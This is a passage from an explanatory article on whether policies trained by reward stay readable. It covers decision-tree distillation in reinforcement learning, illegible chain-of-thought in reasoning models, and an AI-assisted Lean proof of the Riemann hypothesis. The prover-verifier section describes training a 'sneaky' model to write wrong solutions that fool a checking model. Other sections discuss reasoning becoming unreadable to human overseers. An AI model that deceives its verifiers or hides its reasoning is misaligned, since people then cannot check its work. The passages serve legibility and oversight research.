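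Tables have also overturned expert opinion. For more than a century, players believed that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by using a particular defensive position. Computers showed in the 1980s that the bishops normally win, though it can take 66 moves.

A strategy can therefore baffle experts even if it wasn't learned by reward. Some of the difficulty comes from the game itself, when the best play depends on many exceptions and has no short description. But the comparison doesn't rule out reward as a partial cause, because the tables and AlphaZero both select moves only for the result, regardless of whether people find them natural. A program trained to imitate grandmasters would play more familiar moves.

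People can sometimes learn from the tables with practice. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a king and queen against a king and rook when a computer defended using a table. Players considered this a routine win, but the computer's defensive moves looked so unnatural that Browne failed to finish within the 50 moves the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and captured the rook on move 50.

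## How much performance does a readable policy give up?

Most tasks fall between the counter game, which has a short rule for perfect play, and the chess endings for which nobody has found one. Requiring an interpretable policy, such as a small decision tree or a short program, may reduce the reward a lot, slightly, or not at all. Researchers have measured the difference in reward on control problems, video games and factory scheduling.

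### The best policy and the one training finds

As before, J(π) is the average reward that a policy π earns per episode. The readable policies are a subset of all policies, so

best J among readable policies ≤ best J among all policies.

Requiring a readable policy can't raise the best achievable score, but it may not lower it either. In the counter game, the best achievable score is the same with or without this requirement.

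Training seldom finds the best policy in either set, however. Suppose perfect play earns 100 points and the best tree of a permitted size earns 97. If training produces a network that earns 90 and a tree that earns 94, the tree scores 4 points higher, even though the restriction lowers the best possible score by 3. This can happen because a small tree is less able to fit chance patterns in its training data. The gap between a trained network and a trained tree therefore reflects both the effect of the restriction and the shortcomings of the two training methods.

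### An assumption that people rarely check

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without measuring it. Rudin wants courts and hospitals to use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of adding explanations to models that nobody can read. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, they can't know how much accuracy, if any, they would have lost by using one.

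These arguments mainly concern single predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In a sequence of decisions, each action affects which states come next, so small errors can do more harm. A copy that departs from a good policy on 1 percent of steps will depart from it at least once in 87 percent of 200-step episodes, and one departure may lead to states the copy never learned to handle. But many choices barely affect the outcome, and a policy only has to handle the states it reaches. A simple policy may do well by avoiding complicated situations, as Shin Jin-seo did against KataGo.

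In 2022, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved that a small decision tree can always solve certain mazes optimally, so using one there gives up no performance. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that this doesn't establish that people can read the tree. Its tests are "oblique", meaning that each compares a weighted sum of several measurements with a threshold.

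### A tree with one test

In the standard task MountainCar, a car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on the hill to its right. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth. The state is the car's position x and velocity v, and the actions are to push left, coast or push right. The agent loses one point per step until the car reaches the flag.

A tree with a single test can do this:

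- If the car is moving left, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

The tree's three *nodes* are the test and two *leaves*, which give the actions. It works because pushing in the direction of motion always adds energy, so the car climbs higher with each swing until it reaches the flag.

Kohler and colleagues print a different policy for the same task. It calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

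push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a car moving left at v = −0.02 gets scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so this policy pushes left, as the tree does. At v = −0.005 the scores are 0.24, −0.64 and 0.39, so it pushes right while the car is still rolling left, and starts to turn the car around sooner than the tree would. Few people would notice this from the nine numbers, though anyone can check it with a calculator.

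### Copying a network into a tree

The most common way to get a readable policy is *distillation*, which trains a network by reward and then trains a simpler policy to imitate it. The network serves as the teacher. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER:

1. Run the teacher for several episodes and record each state with the action the teacher takes there.
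2. Give each state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the total future reward the teacher expects from s, and min Q(s, a) is what it would expect after taking the worst available action first.
3. Draw a sample of the records in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the new tree, record the states it reaches, and label each with the action the teacher would have taken. Add these to the records and return to step 2.
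5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in testing.

Because of step 4, if the tree makes a mistake and reaches a state the teacher never visits, it learns what to do there in the next round of training.

The weights focus the tree's limited number of tests on the states where the choice of action matters most. Suppose a policy has to balance a pole on a cart. When the pole is upright, the teacher's estimate might be 100 more points, or 99 after a wrong push, so the weight is 1. When the pole is leaning badly, a wrong push might cut the estimate from 100 to 5, so the weight is 95 and the state appears 95 times as often in the sample as the upright one.

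Bastani and colleagues used an invented corridor to prove that judging policies by how often they agree with a teacher can favour the worse policy. In one version, the best reward, 30, is down a side turning near the left end, and the right end gives 29.5. The teacher walks left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten states it visits, but it misses the turning and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees in only one of its ten states and earns 29.5.

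The weights also made the trees much smaller in practice. On a version of Pong that gives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, a VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of a possible 21. A perfect score took 769 nodes, about six times as many. Without the weights, the same two scores took 3,459 and 7,967 nodes. Three nodes were enough for a perfect score on the task of moving a cart to the right while balancing its pole.

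Software can check a decision tree exhaustively. In a simplified Pong with no opponent, a 31-node tree earned a perfect score in 50 test games. A checking program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and missed the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The original network handled that position correctly, but they had no practical way to check whether it failed from others.

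*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. Results from distillation can therefore overstate how large a tree must be and how much performance it loses.

### Training the readable policy itself

SYMPOL, introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), takes the other approach and trains a decision tree directly by reward, without copying another policy. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to their parameters, but a tree's choice of which measurement to test can't change by a small amount. SYMPOL therefore uses the ordinary tree to choose actions but calculates the adjustments as if its tests were gradual. This lets it use the standard algorithm PPO unchanged. People read the same policy that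 earned the reward, so nothing is lost in a later conversion.

Programs are harder to train this way, so researchers usually search for them. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for programs that behaved like it. The programs could drive more smoothly than the network and transferred more easily to situations not encountered in training.

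In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for a program without a neural network to copy. Their method, ProRL, shares its name with an unrelated study of language models. The program schedules factory jobs that each need several machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. At each step, it chooses one of five rules that factories already use, such as starting the shortest operation first. The search makes random changes to the program's structure, tunes the numbers in each new version, and keeps the version that produces the best schedules.

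One program it found works like this:

- If 1.00 + 0.79LD − 0.84AM + 1.20AO − 0.84JD − 1.84ST > 0, choose the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24LD + 1.66AM + 1.35AO − 1.98JD + 1.46ST > 0, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, choose the shortest operation.

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations available. LD, JD and ST measure how evenly the machines' loads, the jobs' remaining times and the shortest remaining operations are balanced. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program uses the first rule. If ST rises to 0.8, the first sum falls to −0.317 and the second is 0.453, so the program switches to the second rule.

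Hu and colleagues compared these programs with a network trained with PPO to choose among the same five rules. The programs did better on all 16 groups of test problems. For 100 jobs on 20 machines, their schedules took 1.02 percent longer than the best known, compared with 7.06 percent for the network. The difference probably comes more from the training methods than from the form of the policy. The only reward comes when the schedule is complete, so PPO has to estimate the value of every intermediate state, whereas the program search compares finished schedules.

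Networks that could schedule individual operations, or revise whole schedules, did better against the programs. The best of them beat the programs on 13 of the 16 groups, by at most 3.1 percentage points. Part of that difference may come from limiting the programs to five rules rather than from making them readable. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate program for each problem, so the scores don't show how well one program would handle a new problem.

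### Ten control tasks

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) used the method from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) to distill networks for ten standard tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Higher scores are better, including when the scores are negative.

| Task | Network | Tree |
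|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −84 | −86 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum (holding a pendulum upright) | −174 | −207 |
| Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
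| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost little performance on most of the simpler tasks but kept only 56 percent of the network's score on HalfCheetah and 46 percent on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few to control these robots. On the first version of LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network, perhaps because the network had learned quirks of its training that the tree could not reproduce.

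The percentage a tree keeps also depends on how good its teacher was. Bastani and colleagues had earlier distilled a half-cheetah network into a tree with 9,757 nodes, or nearly 5,000 leaves. It scored 4,014 and kept 96 percent of its teacher's 4,189. The newer tree is about a fifth of that size and scored higher, yet it appears to pay a much larger price because its teacher scored 8,898. (The two studies may have used different versions of the simulator.)

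Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees, replacing branches with single actions. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes, and runs the smaller tree to check its score, because a rarely visited branch may handle an emergency. If the score falls too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing half as many.

On most tasks, pruning had little effect up to a point, after which the score dropped sharply. For CartPole, they could go from eight leaves to six without loss. Occasionally a smaller tree did better, as on Acrobot. The path was less smooth for LunarLander with continuous actions:

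| Leaves | Average score | Share of network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves scored much higher than the one with 121. The spread around each average is between 90 and 160 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, a tree 32 times smaller than the original kept most of the score.

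Kohler and colleagues made a broader comparison, distilling networks into about 40,000 simple policies, including ordinary trees, oblique trees, linear formulas and very small networks. For the Atari games, they replaced the screen image with a list of objects and their positions. Small trees could solve Pong, which has 20 numbers in its list, and more complex policies did worse. No policy solved Seaquest, which has 180 numbers, including the small networks, so the failure wasn't specific to trees. Only about 400 of the policies were for Atari games, however. The best compromise between score and simplicity was a tree for Pong but a small network for LunarLander.

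### Faithful copies that play badly

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) tried to distil networks that play Atari games from the screen image. They first used part of a network to reduce the image to 16 numbers. They then looked for states on the boundary between each pair of actions, recorded what the network did there, and fitted a simple policy to the results. With nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man, this gave just 36 states to learn from.

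Some of the trees slightly outscored their teacher networks, one in Ms. Pac-Man and two in RoadRunner. Agreement with the teacher predicted the score poorly. One copy in Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action as its teacher in 82.9 percent of states but played badly, while a tree in RoadRunner agreed with its teacher in only 54.7 percent of states and outscored it.

In the follow-up study, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), the networks trained with A2C, one of three training methods, took the same action in every state of both Atari games. If the A2C network in the earlier study was similarly weak, beating it in RoadRunner was not much of an achievement. The new study also trained its copies on every state the network visited, not just the boundary states. For the other two training methods, the table gives each copy's score as a percentage of its teacher's.

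| Game and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression, which had disastrous results, uses one formula to predict the number of an action and then rounds the result. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a prediction halfway between left and right fires the main engine. Logistic regression did well, and it also uses linear formulas, but with a separate one for each action. Linear regression's results therefore don't mean that linear formulas are too simple.

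With the DQN teacher in LunarLander, the tree matched the network's action in 78 percent of states but earned less than half the network's score. Logistic regression matched it in 73 percent and earned nearly twice the network's score. As in the corridor, actions in a few important states can affect the score more than actions in hundreds of unimportant ones.

The right measure depends on what the copy is for. A copy that will replace the network needs a high score, whether or not it agrees with the network. A copy meant to explain the network has to agree with it, including when the network is wrong. The RoadRunner tree, with 54.7 percent agreement, could therefore be a good replacement but would be a misleading explanation.

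In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) train a linear policy to match the network's actions generally, with extra weight on choices that affect the reward. In financial trading, for instance, buying or not buying makes little difference while prices are steady, so a copy with limited capacity should focus on matching the network when prices move sharply.

### Counting nodes instead of asking readers

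Most of these studies use size as a stand-in for readability. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, but acknowledge that a larger tree may be easier to read if its tests make more sense. Size is also an ambiguous measure of the effort needed to follow a policy. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only ten of them. Working out by hand what a LunarLander network with two layers of four units will do requires all 76 of its parameters every time.

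Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code, then measure how long the code takes to choose an action and how much memory it occupies. They use time to represent the effort of following one decision, and memory to represent the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees choose actions faster than networks, but small networks can use less memory than trees. Neither measure accounts for whether the numbers in the code mean anything to the reader.

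The shortest policy isn't always the clearest. In *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024) searched for short programs that choose between two slot machines over 20 plays. One strategy they found is to stay after a win and switch after a loss, which a person would probably write with an "if". The search favored a version that, in effect, starts from the list [0, 1], replaces the last machine's entry with the reward it gave, and picks the machine with the largest entry, or the first machine if they tie. This version does the same thing and counts as simpler, but most readers would need to work through the cases to see that the two are equivalent.

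A few researchers have tested readability on people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a user study in which people found decision trees more interpretable than a neural network, and the trees also performed well. Qian and Zhao gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and asked them to predict the tree's action. They measured accuracy, response time and trust.

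The paper's worked example shows how little understanding such a test requires. Feature 12 is 8,493.874, below 14,173.283, so the reader goes left. Feature 4 is 530.9578, below 2,304.729, so the reader goes left again. Feature 2 is 5,753.206, below 6,694.608, so the answer is action 7. Someone could get every question right without knowing whether the player was chasing a fruit or fleeing a ghost. The 16 features come from inside a neural network, and nobody has named them. Probes like those used on AlphaZero might reveal what some of them represent, but the tree alone does not. The follow-up study tested 50 people, and its four questions appear to use the earlier tree.

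In LunarLander, the measurements have physical meanings. The tree distilled from the PPO network first tests whether the craft is descending faster than 0.05, then whether its rate of rotation is at most 0.02, then whether it is descending faster than 0.1. If all three hold, it fires the main engine. This rule is easy to understand, but Qian and colleagues printed only three levels of the tree to keep it legible, and the 81.8 percent score is for the full tree.

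## Do language models trained by reward stay readable?

A language model's policy is a network with billions of parameters, so nobody can read it the way they might read a small decision tree. But the model also writes out its reasoning, which people can try to follow. This reasoning usually starts out readable because the model learned to write from human text. Reward training can make it less readable, and has done so much more in some models than in others.

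### Rewards that depend only on the answer

Suppose a model writes four solutions to 17 × 24. One adds 340 and 68 to get 408. Another reaches 408 but switches between three languages and includes a line of random words. The other two are wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each correct solution a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of −1. The weight applies to the whole text, so training reinforces the random words as much as the arithmetic.

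If the random words make no difference to the answer, their effects should roughly cancel over many attempts. But the reward doesn't remove them either, so the writing can drift. Odd text might even help, because each extra token, whatever it is, gives the network another round of calculation before it answers. Facebook's bargaining agents drifted away from English under the same kind of reward, which depended only on the final split.

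### English and Chinese in one solution

To produce R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards to train a pretrained model on mathematics, programming and logic problems, without giving it any worked solutions to imitate (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model earned reward for a correct answer and, separately, for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. DeepSeek left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

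R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Some of its new habits were easy to read. It used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often, and "wait", which was almost absent early on, appeared often after step 8,000. But much of its reasoning was hard to follow, and some solutions mixed English and Chinese.

DeepSeek penalised the model only weakly for drifting from a reference version of itself. Every 400 steps, it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the change in the model's writing, but it didn't limit how far the writing could change.

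For R1, the successor, DeepSeek first had the model imitate thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If this counts as much as the reward for a correct answer, and we ignore the reward for format, a correct solution with 90 percent of its words in English gets 1.9, while a wrong one entirely in English gets 1. Being right still matters most. But if the model gets a question right every time, only language affects which solutions get more reward. If four correct solutions have English shares of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, their average reward is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05. GRPO then gives them weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1, as large as the weights for right and wrong answers to 17 × 24. Easy questions can therefore push the model strongly towards one language without any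 conflict with accuracy.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from R1's solutions. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency held steady, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower. The reward may have affected the scores of R1, a far larger model, differently.

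### Nonsense on the way to an answer

A reward that counts English words doesn't measure whether they make sense. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models graduate-level science questions and had an AI judge grade how readable their reasoning was. R1-Zero, R1 and the open reasoning model QwQ often drifted into random words and foreign characters, then gave the final answer in clear prose. In a problem about the molecule benzyne, R1 wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2".

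Reward training is the likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same pretrained model as R1, almost never wrote such text. The six Claude models in the test also stayed much more legible, so strong reasoning doesn't require nonsense. However, these models may have had less reward training on long reasoning than the others.

To find out whether the nonsense was useful, Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became hard to follow and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53 percent, which would take a model from 65 percent correct to about 31 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. But the cut also removed any readable steps that came later, so the fall doesn't show how much the nonsense contributed.

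A second test checked whether strange text is a more powerful way to reason. QwQ attempted each question 100 times, and the test compared the legible attempts with the illegible ones. The illegible attempts were right more often on only some questions, and the average correlation between legibility and correctness was only 0.06. The test compared attempts at the same question because harder questions produced more illegible text, so comparing across questions would have made illegible reasoning look worse than it was.

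The model's performance may therefore depend on some of what it writes in these passages, but not on writing it illegibly. If so, developers could require readable reasoning with little loss in performance.

### Trying to produce unreadable reasoning

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports attempts to produce hard-to-read reasoning on purpose. The researchers took two small models that had learned from R1's solutions, trained them on mathematics problems, and varied the training conditions.

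Raising the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, was the most effective way to produce gibberish. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 100,000 unsuitable tokens are each a millionth as likely as the best one. At a temperature of 1, together they are a tenth as likely as the best token. At 1.5, each is a ten-thousandth as likely, so together they are ten times as likely. A model trained at this temperature has to reach its answers despite sampling many unsuitable tokens, unless it learns to make its good choices far more probable.

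When models were trained at a temperature of 1.5 with a bonus for varied output, accuracy on the school math problems in GSM8K held steady or rose while strange tokens became increasingly common. At 1.3, or without the bonus, few or none appeared. One problem asked how many weeks of babysitting at $80 a week would pay for an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. The model's solution contained scraps of Thai, Korean and computer code, but the two calculations it needed, 800 − 240 = 560 and 560 / 80 = 7, were still readable. In almost every case, the model seemed to have learned to ignore the gibberish. On a larger set of problems, a model trained at 1.5 still wrote some nonsense when the researchers lowered the temperature back to 1.

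They also reversed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the model earned more reward for writing differently. It often solved the problem in ordinary English and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation.

Limits on length seemed more likely to produce a private shorthand, because a model pressed to be brief might learn to pack more meaning into each token. In a short run, a model told to use about 10 tokens cut its solutions to around 270 tokens and got 86.5 percent of problems right, compared with 88.8 percent when told to use 500. When the researchers gradually tightened the limit over a longer run, solutions shrank to about 180 tokens, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 percent to 47 percent. The remaining reasoning was generally readable.

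With a strict limit of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped working problems out. In one problem, A runs 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds. B needs 25 seconds, so B runs 144 metres in A's time and loses by 56 metres. The model answered 14. It wrote five clear sentences that contained no calculation, and two of them were "The result is 14 meters."

None of the runs produced compressed reasoning that was both unreadable and effective. However, the models were small, and a larger model might develop a shorthand that these could not. Developers also would not normally train at such a high temperature.

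### The price of solutions people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI directly measured what is lost by making a model's solutions readable. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. After about 8,000 steps, the solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply, so even this reward eventually penalized long solutions.

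The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People judged the original model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, especially on problems the trained model could not reliably solve. A longer solution is harder to judge in 45 seconds, however clearly it is written, so the test partly measures length.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for solutions that are easy to check. Their method repeats three steps:

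1. A small model, the *verifier*, studies solutions marked right or wrong and learns to score how convincing a solution is.
2. The large model, the *prover*, trains by reward in two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it should write wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original parameters.

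The sneaky role keeps the verifier from trusting a confident style. Each round shows it new mistakes that fooled the previous verifier.

The reward that worked best takes the verifier's score for a solution and subtracts the average score for the batch. Any solution that comes out below zero earns −1. Above zero, a solution earns its score if it suits the prover's role and loses that amount if it doesn't. With invented scores, four solutions would earn the following:

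| Correct? | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| No | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| No | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but in the helpful role it gets no more reward than the wrong ones because the verifier rates it as unconvincing. The method therefore discourages solutions that are hard to check, including some correct ones, which could reduce accuracy.

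By the last round, people judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's. The prover solved many more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

Some of the tax may come from this method. The same network played both roles, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it was also being trained to give wrong answers. The results also depended on the verifier's size. The method worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the prover ended up weak and its solutions hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to read.

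Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could write readable solutions without losing accuracy if it first reasoned in any form and then wrote a separate solution for readers. People could check that solution, but it might not show how the model found the answer.

### Reasoning that helps a weaker model

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) later studied whether other models can use the reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two small models increasingly long opening portions of each correct piece and recorded whether the small models could finish the problem. The *transfer utility* of the model that wrote the reasoning is the small models' average accuracy across these portions. If they got 20, 40,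 60 and 80 percent right after seeing one, two, three and four quarters of the reasoning, the score would be 50 percent. Reasoning that skips steps should score lower because a small model can't fill the gaps.

The paper's results only partly support its summary, which says that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked near the bottom, but Kimi K2 Thinking and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third for transfer utility. Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.35. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in four.

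OpenReasoning-32B's reasoning helped the small models more than Gemma 3 12B's did, even though it averaged 5,716 tokens to Gemma's 686. Length is therefore a poor guide to how useful reasoning is, as node count is for decision trees.

R1's high rank is surprising because it often wrote nonsense in Jose's test. A small model may be able to pick out the useful steps from text that a person couldn't follow, so transfer utility can't replace a test with human readers. Roytburg and colleagues mention that other researchers have used transfer to a weaker model as a training objective. This training improved the models' abilities, but those researchers did not report its effect on legibility.

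### Proofs a computer can check

When the reward depends on a final number, a model can reach the right answer through faulty working. A formal proof rules this out. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof and rejects any that does not follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

A reward for proofs that Lean accepts therefore depends on the working as well as the result, but not on whether the proof is explained. A proof can pass with meaningless names, long detours and no indication of which steps matter.

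Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from this kind of reward, using a method based on AlphaZero's. The state is whatever remains to be proved, an action is the next step of the proof, and the program succeeds when Lean verifies the complete proof. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof did extra training aimed at proving a single theorem, which is an extreme case of learning from a narrow objective. It generated many variants of the problem, practised proving them, and used what it had learned to try to prove the original. For example, a program trying to prove the winning rule for the counter game might first practise on piles of up to six counters, or on a version where players can take up to three.

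In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. According to Clubic's *Une preuve produite par l'IA est-elle vraiment fiable ?*, the mathematicians Tim Gowers and Joseph Myers checked the solutions. Olympiad proofs are short enough for an expert to check.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, is that all the zeros of the *zeta function*, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros are closely tied to how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of a four-page note and about 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda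 não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, said the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement, which lists several independent checking programs. They also confirmed that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean checks only that a proof establishes the theorem as written in the code.

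Nobody, including Alpöge, yet understood the argument. Hindustan Times reports that he had chosen the general approach and Claude then supplied key steps. In a footnote, he admitted that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of the University of Oxford.

The length made the argument look more complicated than it was. Alpöge had said that a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, but he later explained that the number was a joke. He also conceded that the code was "full of garbage". ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers who examined the code found comments in only one file. They also found that the final argument made up 6.6 percent of the code, and that the rest built the tools it needed, many of which had never existed in Lean.

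The volunteers tried deleting everything that the main theorems did not use. This removed only about 8 percent of the code, and they never got the trimmed version to compile. Most of the excess was roundabout reasoning that the proof depended on, so someone had to rewrite it.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude and released two new versions on 25 November. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the readable version has about 300,000 lines and the compact one about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Sernau replaced definitions with their full contents, which produced one long, flat argument and exposed repeated work spread across separate files. Sernau and Claude then simplified the argument and packed the result into new definitions. Some parts needed different mathematics altogether.

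### From a checked proof to an explanation

A shorter proof in Lean is still computer code, and mathematicians want to know the ideas behind it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began writing a guide with help from AI models. The second version, dated 22 November, was 265 pages long, and a central step still depended on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein has since set out the argument in 15 steps. One of the main ideas is to construct mathematical objects that must be divisible by a very large number but cannot themselves be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be 0. The proof uses a much more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size to restrict where the zeros can be.

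Two longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. AI wrote much of the text, and at the start of December no one had completed an independent review of either. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that mathematicians working together could produce a readable proof of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

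An earlier result shows how much shorter an AI-written argument can become once an expert understands it. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on it horribly written. A few weeks later, Superinteressante reports, he said that the argument could fit in half a page. That is enough only for specialists who already know the results it relies on, but most of the difficulty evidently came from the writing.

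The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis may be harder to condense. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says the quasi-Riemann proof combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. The full proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, has suggested one reason why such proofs are hard to learn from. A person who spends months on a problem learns which approaches fail and which steps matter, and this knowledge shapes how they write up the result. Tao calls this knowledge a "penumbra" and thinks machine-generated proofs can be correct and still lack it.

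The public record does not show how much training by reward explains the form of the Riemann proof. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Releasing only code was also partly a personal choice. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge wrote, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway". Lean also requires details that a mathematician would leave out, and its library lacked much of the necessary theory. When Anthropic's researchers later worked to make the proof more readable, Claude wrote a version 58 times shorter.

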